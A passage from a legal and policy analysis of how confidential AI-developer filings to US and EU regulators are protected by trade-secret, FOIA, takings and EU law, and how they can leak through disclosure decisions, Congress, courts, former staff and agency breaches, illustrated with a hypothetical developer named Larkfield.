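The company had more success with the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a criminal law that forbids federal officials to reveal information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, income or spending in any way "not authorized by law". The Court held that the act also limits what agencies do officially, rejecting the government's argument that it was aimed only at individual employees. A Labor Department regulation allowed release in the public interest, but it did not count as legal authority because Congress had never given the department power to publish business secrets and the department had issued the regulation without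 asking for public comment. BIS therefore could not make it lawful to publish Larkfield's report just by issuing its own regulation.

Other laws can authorize disclosure. If no FOIA exemption covers a record, FOIA requires its release and the Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit it. A valid decision under section 705(d) of the DPA to lift secrecy for the national defense would probably also authorize disclosure, because Congress wrote that power into the statute.

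The Trade Secrets Act could require agencies to withhold business records that Exemption 4 only permits them to withhold. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least everything the exemption covers, so an agency must withhold those records unless another law authorizes release. But the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 notes that *Argus Leader* widened the exemption, so the act may no longer cover everything in it. The Seventh Circuit had suggested in 1984 that the act protects only secrets whose disclosure could be "devastating", and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit left the question open. The act should protect Larkfield's filtering rules on any of these readings. The start date of its training run is private but not very valuable, so on the narrower reading BIS could choose to publish it.

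### Why prosecutions are rare

An official who violates the Trade Secrets Act faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from office. General sentencing law allows a fine of up to $100,000, ten times the maximum under the Defense Production Act. Only federal prosecutors can bring a case under the Trade Secrets Act. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court found no sign that Congress meant to let companies sue under the act, and saw no need for such suits because companies could already go to court under another law.

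Prosecutors have seldom used the Trade Secrets Act. One of the few cases to reach an appeals court, *United States v. Wallington* (1989), concerned a customs official who had passed on the results of background checks, not a company's secrets. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction but read the act to apply only when an official knows that disclosure is forbidden. An official who released Larkfield's report by mistake, or on the advice of agency lawyers, would probably not be prosecuted. The Justice Department also defends agencies when companies sue them, so it would have to prosecute an official for a release that its own lawyers might be defending. The act is much more useful to Larkfield as grounds for asking a judge to block a release.

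### Notice and the reverse-FOIA suit

A company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 to stop a release. The Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or break the law, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler* that a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act breaks the law in this sense.

To contest a release, a company must first know that someone has requested its information. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains that Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to notify submitters when someone requests business information that the agency may have to disclose. The agency must give the submitter a reasonable time to object. If it rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before the release, so that the company can go to court. The agency can skip the notice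 in some situations, such as when it plans to withhold the record or the information is already public.

These steps apply only to FOIA requests, so Larkfield would get no notice under them if BIS published a table on its own initiative or sent the report to a congressional committee. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that received no notice would have to rely on the agency's own regulations.

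In a reverse-FOIA suit, a company tries to stop an agency from releasing a record. The company must prove that the agency should not release it, whereas in an ordinary FOIA case the agency must prove that an exemption applies. Judges normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided, and they don't substitute their own view for the agency's. If the company predicts that release will hurt it and the agency makes an equally plausible prediction that it won't, the agency wins.

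Larkfield would therefore have to make its case to BIS before it sued. In 1993 a judge upheld the Securities and Exchange Commission's rejection of many confidentiality claims by the insurance broker Alexander & Alexander. The commission had given the firm far more time than its rules required. The judge also struck out a sworn statement because the firm had not given it to the commission. Larkfield should send BIS sworn evidence about each field with the report, or at the latest with its objection.

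An agency can lose in court if it ignores a company's evidence against disclosure. In the 1990s, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas won a permanent order blocking NASA from releasing the company's information, because NASA had decided to release it without rebutting the company's evidence or collecting any of its own. A judge later refused to let NASA fill the gaps in its record, saying the agency was not entitled to a second chance.

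A company can sue to block disclosure only after the agency has made a final decision to release the record, so Larkfield could not get an order in advance telling BIS never to disclose its report. Once the agency releases the record, a court can no longer prevent disclosure. If the requester withdraws the request, the case ends without a ruling, and the company may have to sue again if someone else asks for the same record.

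### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company that cannot stop a release may still be able to claim compensation from the government. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it destroys the secret by publishing it.

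To sell pesticides, Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental studies that had cost it more than $23 million. Congress changed the rules on these studies twice, and the Court considered each period separately.

| When Monsanto filed the data | What pesticide law provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
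| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Warning that the agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

The outcome depended on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 it did, because Congress had explicitly promised to keep marked trade secrets confidential. After 1978 Monsanto knew the agency could disclose the studies and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

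Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act to protect its earliest data. The Court replied that the act punishes officials for unauthorized disclosure but doesn't promise companies that Congress or an agency with the proper authority won't allow disclosure later. The Court added that Monsanto was in a heavily regulated industry and should have expected that the government might one day want to publish safety data. Justice O'Connor disagreed and would have protected the early data too.

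Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, the Court refused to stop the agency. Monsanto could ask for compensation afterwards in a court that hears money claims against the United States, and the Constitution does not require the government to pay in advance.

### Applying Monsanto to Larkfield

Larkfield's answers to a DPA survey resemble the data from the middle period. Section 705(d) promises secrecy to a company that asks for it, and Larkfield is more sympathetic than a company seeking a license because it would have to answer or face prosecution. Its claim would be weaker if an official used the national-defense override to publish the filtering rules, since the government would argue that the statute gave Larkfield notice of this possibility from the start. The claim would be much stronger if BIS published the rules without an official invoking the override.

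Larkfield could claim only for information that counts as property. The filtering rules probably do, but wanting to keep the cluster's address secret is not enough to make it a trade secret.

A company's voluntary disclosure under the 2026 executive order looks more like Monsanto's earliest data, because Congress has made no general promise of secrecy for the program. A signed agreement with the testing agency would help the company more than the order itself. Software flaws the company reported under the 2015 information-sharing act would be better protected, since that statute explicitly promises secrecy.

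Suppose instead that Congress required developers to report their red-team results and announced that the government would publish them when the model went on sale. Larkfield would have little chance of compensation for reports it filed after the announcement, because it would have known the terms when it filed them, as Monsanto did after 1978.

The company might still argue that the government cannot attach such a condition to ordinary business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described a permit to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable government benefit, but refused to treat the right to sell raisins the same way. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon seems closer to a pesticide. A general-purpose office assistant is harder to classify, partly because the same model may also be able to help build such a weapon.

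### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is using these arguments against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on their own websites. Because developers publish the summary themselves instead of filing it confidentially with the government, no official holds a secret that the Trade Secrets Act or a reverse-FOIA suit could protect. A developer that wants to keep the information private has to challenge the law itself.

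AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022. The required summary of training data must be "high-level" but cover at least twelve topics, including the data's sources and size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. Unlike SB 53, which allows redactions, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. It also has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

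xAI sued to block California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025 and published a short summary the next day, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It argued that requiring a fuller summary would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and punish it under a law too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued.

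Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, and that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. PPC Land reports that courts in the Ninth Circuit expect a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field.

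A company can meet that demand without publishing the secret, because judges can accept sealed evidence. Larkfield could give a judge its filtering rules under seal and point to the line of the summary that would reveal them. This would also expose a weakness in the argument, because a developer can state that it filtered its data without explaining the filter, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show why an equally general one would harm it more than it harmed OpenAI and Anthropic.

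xAI's best property argument is that the law reaches back to 2022. A developer that built a model in 2023 could not have known that California would pass AB 2013 in September 2024, and cannot now undo the release. Hattingh replies that no tradition protected summaries of AI training data, and that California already requires disclosures about products such as pesticides and cleaning fluids. But the Supreme Court described Monsanto's industry as heavily regulated, which is different from being new. xAI's argument gets weaker every year, because developers of new models know about the law before they collect the data.

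The First Amendment claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. He also distinguished a duty to publish from a duty to report to the government, which suggests that a law requiring only confidential filing might be easier to defend. Hattingh makes a similar point about property, that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest with less harm to the company.

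xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed in support of the law. It argues that rules requiring accurate facts about commercial products should face a relaxed test. The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The trial court has paused the case in the meantime, and developers still have to publish. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so even a win for xAI would not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

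### The right to go to court first in the EU

*AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986) gave European companies a right to challenge a release before it happens. The European Commission was investigating AKZO, a large Dutch chemical company, after a complaint from ECS, a small British competitor. ECS wanted some of AKZO's papers for a lawsuit in England. The Commission decided the papers were not confidential, gave them to ECS and told AKZO afterwards.

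The Court of Justice annulled the decision, but by then ECS had read AKZO's papers. The Court held that the Commission must let a company argue that a document contains business secrets, issue a reasoned decision if it disagrees, and then give the company time to go to court before releasing the document. The Court didn't need to decide whether AKZO's papers were secret, since AKZO had lost the chance to prevent their release.

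The one-week pause in the AI Office's 2026 procedural rules follows the same principle. Larkfield would have to use that week to seek an interim order suspending the release. To get one, it must show a plausible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favor. PTC, the drug company that fought the European Medicines Agency over a clinical-trial report, obtained such an order in 2016. PTC later lost the case, but the order kept the report confidential while the EU's General Court considered it. For an AI developer such as Larkfield, a delay of that length could matter more than the judgment, because its model might be obsolete by the time the court ruled.

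After a wrongful release, a company can claim damages from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must prove that a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it directly caused a real loss. Article 78 of the AI Act should qualify as such a rule. The loss is harder to prove. In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), the Commission had published a statement that an Italian manufacturer had supplied a shipyard with substandard tanks. The General Court found that this breached professional secrecy and awarded the company €20,000 for damage to its reputation, but rejected its claims for financial losses.

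### After a release

A company that acts quickly after a mistaken release may still be able to stop the information from spreading, if few people have seen it. In *Myers v. Williams* (1993), an agency accidentally sent a secret chemical formula to a FOIA requester, and a federal judge in Oregon temporarily barred the requester from passing it on. If BIS emailed Larkfield's filtering rules to one journalist, Larkfield could seek a similar order. However, the journalist would have a stronger free-speech defense than a commercial requester, and an order against one person would be useless once the rules were online.

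A company may also be able to sue the United States for an official's wrongful act under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Jerome Stevens, a small drug maker, sued after the Food and Drug Administration posted some of the company's trade secrets on its website. The D.C. Circuit let the claim go ahead in 2005, reasoning that officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets when the law forbids it. The suit depended on an identifiable mistake, so the company could not have sued on this ground if the agency had released the same information lawfully.

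Whichever claim Larkfield chose, it would have to put a price on its loss. It could show what it spent on developing the filtering rules, but its actual loss would depend on how many rivals used them and how much time they saved. Rivals keep their training methods secret, so Larkfield might never find out. Disclosure of a cluster's location is even harder to remedy, because a court can't value the added risk of sabotage with any confidence and can't remove that risk by moving the building.

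## Hacks, leaks and sharing inside government

Between 2020 and 2024, hackers broke into three government bodies that held confidential company filings. Nobody has reported that they took an AI training disclosure, but the filings were similar in many ways to Larkfield's report. They covered how companies make a vaccine, how chemical plants guard dangerous materials and, according to press reports, who wants to invest in American businesses. Officials can also lawfully share a filing with other agencies, legislators, courts and contractors, and hackers can target any of the copies.

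### Vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, was deciding whether to approve the first covid-19 vaccines. Hackers got into its systems and read part of the application from Pfizer and BioNTech. Pfizer stressed in its *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* that nobody had breached either company's computers. Moderna also acknowledged that the hackers had seen documents about its vaccine (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*).

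EU law forbids the European Medicines Agency's staff and outside experts to reveal professional secrets, even after they leave, but that duty did not protect the agency's data from hackers. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the agency traced the breach to a single IT application. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an unfinished page from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, repeats press reports that the attackers sent employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues, then used malware to intercept the agency's mail. Unnamed sources blamed Russian and Chinese intelligence.

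More than 40 megabytes of files from EMA's review of the vaccines appeared on the dark web, according to *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world. The files included internal EMA emails about the review from November. Individual emails were genuine, but EMA found that the hackers had selected messages from different users, combined them and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

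Someone who stole Larkfield's red-team results could mislead people in the same way, by publishing the nine flaws the model found before safeguards without saying that it found only one afterwards. Larkfield could correct the story only by publishing more of its report. The regulator might be unable to help, because its duty of secrecy would still apply.

The leak also had some public value. *The BMJ* used the files to discuss the instability of mRNA, the vaccines' active ingredient, an issue that a regulator would normally have discussed with the companies in private. EMA's updates mention a criminal investigation, but no conviction or payment to the companies has come to light. Damages would have been harder to win for the leak than for secrets an agency had published itself, because a company would have had to prove that EMA's security was bad enough to count as a serious breach of EU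 law.

### Security plans for chemical plants

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps other federal agencies defend their networks. It also ran an online filing system for plants that store chemicals terrorists might want. The plants listed their chemicals, assessed their own weak points and described how they guarded their sites, so the filings closely resemble Larkfield's description of how it secures its model weights.

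Strong secrecy rules covered the filings. A statute (6 U.S.C. 623) protected them from public release, and regulations limited access to trained people who needed the information.

CISA (2024) told the companies by letter that an intruder was in the system from 23 to 26 January 2024. The intruder had installed a web shell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely, on an Ivanti remote-access device, according to the agency's explanation quoted in Security Affairs. The intruder used the web shell several times over two days. CISA found no sign that anyone had gone beyond that device or copied any filings, but warned that the intruder might have seen security plans and assessments of weak points. CISA (2024) sent another letter to people whose personal details the plants had submitted.

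The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports the agency's assurance that all the data in the system was encrypted. Hackers cannot read encrypted files without the key, so encryption may have prevented a much worse loss.

The CISA program that needed the files had expired in July 2023, six months before the attack, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. The agency could no longer make plants follow their security plans, but it still kept the plans on a system connected to the internet. BIS could end up in a similar position with the answers to its 2024 survey if Congress let the DPA expire.

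The companies waited almost five months for CISA's letters, which it sent on 20 June, although The Record had reported the incident in March. Larkfield could probably limit outgoing traffic at its backup site within days if it knew that a thief had read about the gap. Neither section 705(d) of the DPA nor Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to tell a company that someone has stolen its report. No public record shows that anyone was punished for the chemical-plant intrusion or that the plants were compensated.

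### The Treasury breach

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. An AI developer that raises money abroad may have to describe its technology and customers to CFIUS. A different section of the DPA protects these filings in much stronger terms than section 705(d). It explicitly exempts them from FOIA and forbids officials to make them public, with few exceptions. CFIUS regulations also apply the criminal penalties in section 705(d) to anyone who unlawfully discloses the filings.

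In December 2024 the Treasury learned that hackers had entered its systems through BeyondTrust, a company that sold it software for remote technical support. According to TechTarget (2024), the hackers had obtained an API key, which works much like a password, for BeyondTrust's service. The Treasury told Congress on 30 December that this was a "major cybersecurity incident". It did not reveal how many computers the hackers had reached or what kind of documents they might have (OPB, *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident*, 2024).

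Most of what the public knows about the targets comes from unnamed officials. Fortune (2025) cited a *Washington Post* report that the hackers had breached the Treasury Secretary's office and the office that runs economic sanctions. CNN's sources said the hackers had also breached CFIUS's systems, according to SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that reviews foreign investments* (2025). BeyondMachines' *U.S. Treasury Department reports breach, stolen documents by hackers* lists a total of more than 400 computers and 3,000 unclassified files, some of them connected to CFIUS, but the Treasury's letter did not include these figures.

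No stolen CFIUS filing has surfaced in public. This would not reassure a company whose filing was stolen, because a government that steals business secrets for its own firms has no reason to publish them. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker it linked to the breach. The sanctions freeze any American assets Yin has but do not help the companies.

### Attacks on the agencies that hold AI filings

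Hackers have attacked the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, at least twice in 2026. In March they stole data from the cloud accounts behind the Commission's public websites. They got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, which the Commission had installed through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that they took 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from websites run by up to 71 EU bodies and departments. On 28 March an extortion group published all of the data, which included names, email addresses and some messages that members of the public had sent. The Commission reported that its internal systems were not affected.

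The attack in the fall did reach internal systems. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed four weeks later that the attackers had used AI tools. The attack disrupted several internal applications for about ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). On 23 November the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a training website, that the attackers had leaked personal data, including names and email addresses. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would not confirm that the attack was under control. The Commission suspects a China-backed group, according to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026), but has not publicly blamed anyone.

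By late November the Commission had not reported losing any developer's file from the AI Office, but it was still investigating. CERT-EU expects more attacks like this one. It warned on 4 November that ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding security flaws, would make automated attacks faster and more successful.

In the United States, neither BIS nor NIST had announced a theft of AI developers' filings by early December 2026, but hackers have previously broken into the Commerce Department, which includes both agencies. In 2006 BIS had to replace hundreds of computers after an intrusion through Chinese servers. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The email breach is relevant because BIS proposed in 2024 to receive AI developers' quarterly notifications by email.

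### Other agencies and Congress

When one agency shares information with another, the Paperwork Reduction Act (44 U.S.C. 3510) subjects the receiving agency's staff to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the first agency's staff. If BIS sent Larkfield's report to the Pentagon, a Pentagon official who leaked it would therefore face the same prosecution as a BIS official. This answers part of Larkfield's objection to sharing, but the Pentagon's computers might be less secure than those at BIS, and someone could send a FOIA request to either agency.

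Congress has far more freedom to obtain companies' confidential information. Agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from it, though the Justice Department takes "Congress" to mean committees, not individual members acting on their own. Companies have rarely persuaded courts to stop agencies from giving Congress their information. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural-gas reserves, because Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would make them public.

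The Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecutions over what they say in official proceedings, even when they reveal a secret. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that prosecutors could not question Gravel or his aides about it. A senator could read out the description of Larkfield's backup site in the same way, and only the Senate could punish that senator. The protection does not cover a senator who gives the document to a newspaper.

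Congress has set rules for itself in some secrecy laws. The export-control statute that BIS administers lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee obtain a company's license application. The committee may disclose it only if the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The CFIUS law also applies its secrecy rules to members of Congress and their staff. Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, so a committee that obtained Larkfield's survey answers would have no comparable procedure to follow.

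An agency may still be able to withhold a document from the public after sharing it with Congress. The D.C. Circuit held in 1979 that the Army could still withhold a memo from FOIA requesters after giving it to a congressman.

### Courts, contractors and former officials

A FOIA exemption does not protect a document from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. If authors sued Larkfield over its scanned books, they could demand the company's own copy of the report, because the secrecy rules for officials do not cover it. The Supreme Court ruled this way on census forms in 1961, when it let the Federal Trade Commission obtain copies that a paper company had kept. Congress changed the census law the following year to protect such copies, but it has not done the same for copies of answers to DPA surveys.

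Judges usually handle trade secrets with protective orders, which may allow only outside lawyers and named experts to see a document. This works as long as the court's own files are secure. In January 2021, an intrusion into the federal courts' electronic filing system came to light. Courts then began accepting the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device, and storing them on computers with no network connection. In August 2025, the courts confirmed further attacks on the system.

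The Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so a contractor who tested Larkfield's model for the government might be bound only by a contract and not face the Act's criminal penalties. Section 705(d) covers contractors better because it applies to "any person", with a maximum sentence of one year. Charles Littlejohn, an Internal Revenue Service contractor who gave news organizations the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, was sentenced to five years in prison in January 2024 under a tax-secrecy law that covers contractors.

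Staff who leave are the hardest to control. Federal ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but does not stop them from working for that company. A BIS analyst who had read Larkfield's filtering rules could join a rival and steer it away from experiments that Larkfield had already found useless. No document would change hands, so Larkfield would struggle to prove that the advice came from its report. EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. This gives the AI Office a chance to prevent such a move, though two years is a long time to keep an engineer out of the industry.

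| Law | Other agencies | Legislators | Contractors | Staff who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705(d) | Probably allowed, but the text is unclear | No specific rule | Criminal penalty applies | Criminal penalty applies |
| Trade Secrets Act | Allowed where another law authorizes it | Does not normally block a committee's request | Mostly outside the act | Unclear, since the text refers to current officials |
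| 2015 information-sharing act | Allowed for listed purposes | No specific rule | Same limits on use as officials | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Allowed between authorities | No specific rule | Duty applies | Duty continues under the EU treaty |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed for incident and employee reports | Allowed for the same reports | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### How often agencies lose company data

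The incidents above do not show what share of confidential filings is stolen, because nobody publishes how many filings governments hold or how many have been stolen. Some thefts go undetected. Others are kept secret, or become public only because a journalist finds out, as happened with the chemical filings. Large breaches also attract more attention than an official showing a document to a friend.

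US federal agencies reported about 32,000 security incidents in the 2023 financial year and classed 11 of them as major. The total includes lost equipment and misuse by staff, and it does not show how many incidents exposed a company's secrets.

Audits can show how well agencies protect their systems, even if no one has attacked them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed information security as a high-risk area across the government since 1997. As of May 2024, agencies had yet to carry out 567 of the 1,610 public recommendations on cybersecurity that the office had made since 2010. That is about a third, which is a large share even though some of them are surely minor.

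The Commerce Department's inspector general produced more direct evidence in 2022 by staging an attack on the Census Bureau, which works under one of the strictest secrecy laws in the government. The testers took over an administrator's account without the bureau noticing and obtained personal information about its employees. The test did not involve BIS, whose systems may be better or worse, but it shows that a strict secrecy law does not guarantee good security.

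The European Court of Auditors similarly concluded in March 2022 that the EU's institutions were not prepared enough for the threats they faced. It reported that significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. The EU responded with a 2023 regulation that requires each institution to report a significant incident to CERT-EU within 24 hours. The Commission told CERT-EU about the March 2026 breach the day after its first alerts, six days after the hackers obtained the key.

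### Collecting less and storing it more safely

The simplest protection is for the regulator not to hold the information. Larkfield has to store its filtering rules somewhere, but it doesn't have to put a copy on a government network. A central file is also a more tempting target than any one company's, because a thief who broke into BIS could take the reports of up to 15 developers at once.

Regulators can reduce the risk without giving up the information entirely. BIS could ask for a range instead of an exact compute figure. It could store cluster addresses separately from company names, or keep them on a computer with no network connection, as the courts do with their most sensitive documents. It could also read the security description at Larkfield's office.

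Larkfield could also keep its full report and send BIS only a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the report would produce a different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the text. If someone later stole Larkfield's weights, BIS could demand the report, recalculate the code and check that the company had not rewritten the report after the theft. To hash a single number, such as the chip count, Larkfield would have to add a long random string first, because otherwise a thief could try every plausible number until one matched.

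The reply is that regulators need the details to do their work. A hash proves that Larkfield has not altered its report, but doesn't show whether the report was true or whether the backup site was safe. BIS would learn about the missing traffic limit only after a theft that the limit might have prevented. The AI Office cannot judge a model from a sealed file, just as EMA could not have judged a vaccine from one. Officials also need to compare companies, which is difficult if each report stays in a different building and inspectors are not allowed to take notes. A company in financial trouble might lose its records or refuse to let inspectors in.

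Leaving the data with developers does not make it safe either, because hackers and dishonest employees attack companies too. A regulator that never sees a company's security description cannot tell whether the company is careful.

The case for collecting less is strongest for facts that officials need only once. Once an inspector confirms that Larkfield has fixed its backup site, BIS has little use for a description of the old gap. The chemical filings show the danger of keeping such material once it is no longer needed. Article 78 requires EU authorities to delete data they no longer need, but a US agency generally may not destroy a federal record until the National Archives has approved a disposal schedule. BIS would need a schedule with short deadlines before it collected the reports.

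Officials may need the training compute figure for years to track how fast the industry is advancing. They could keep that number and discard most of the details submitted with it.
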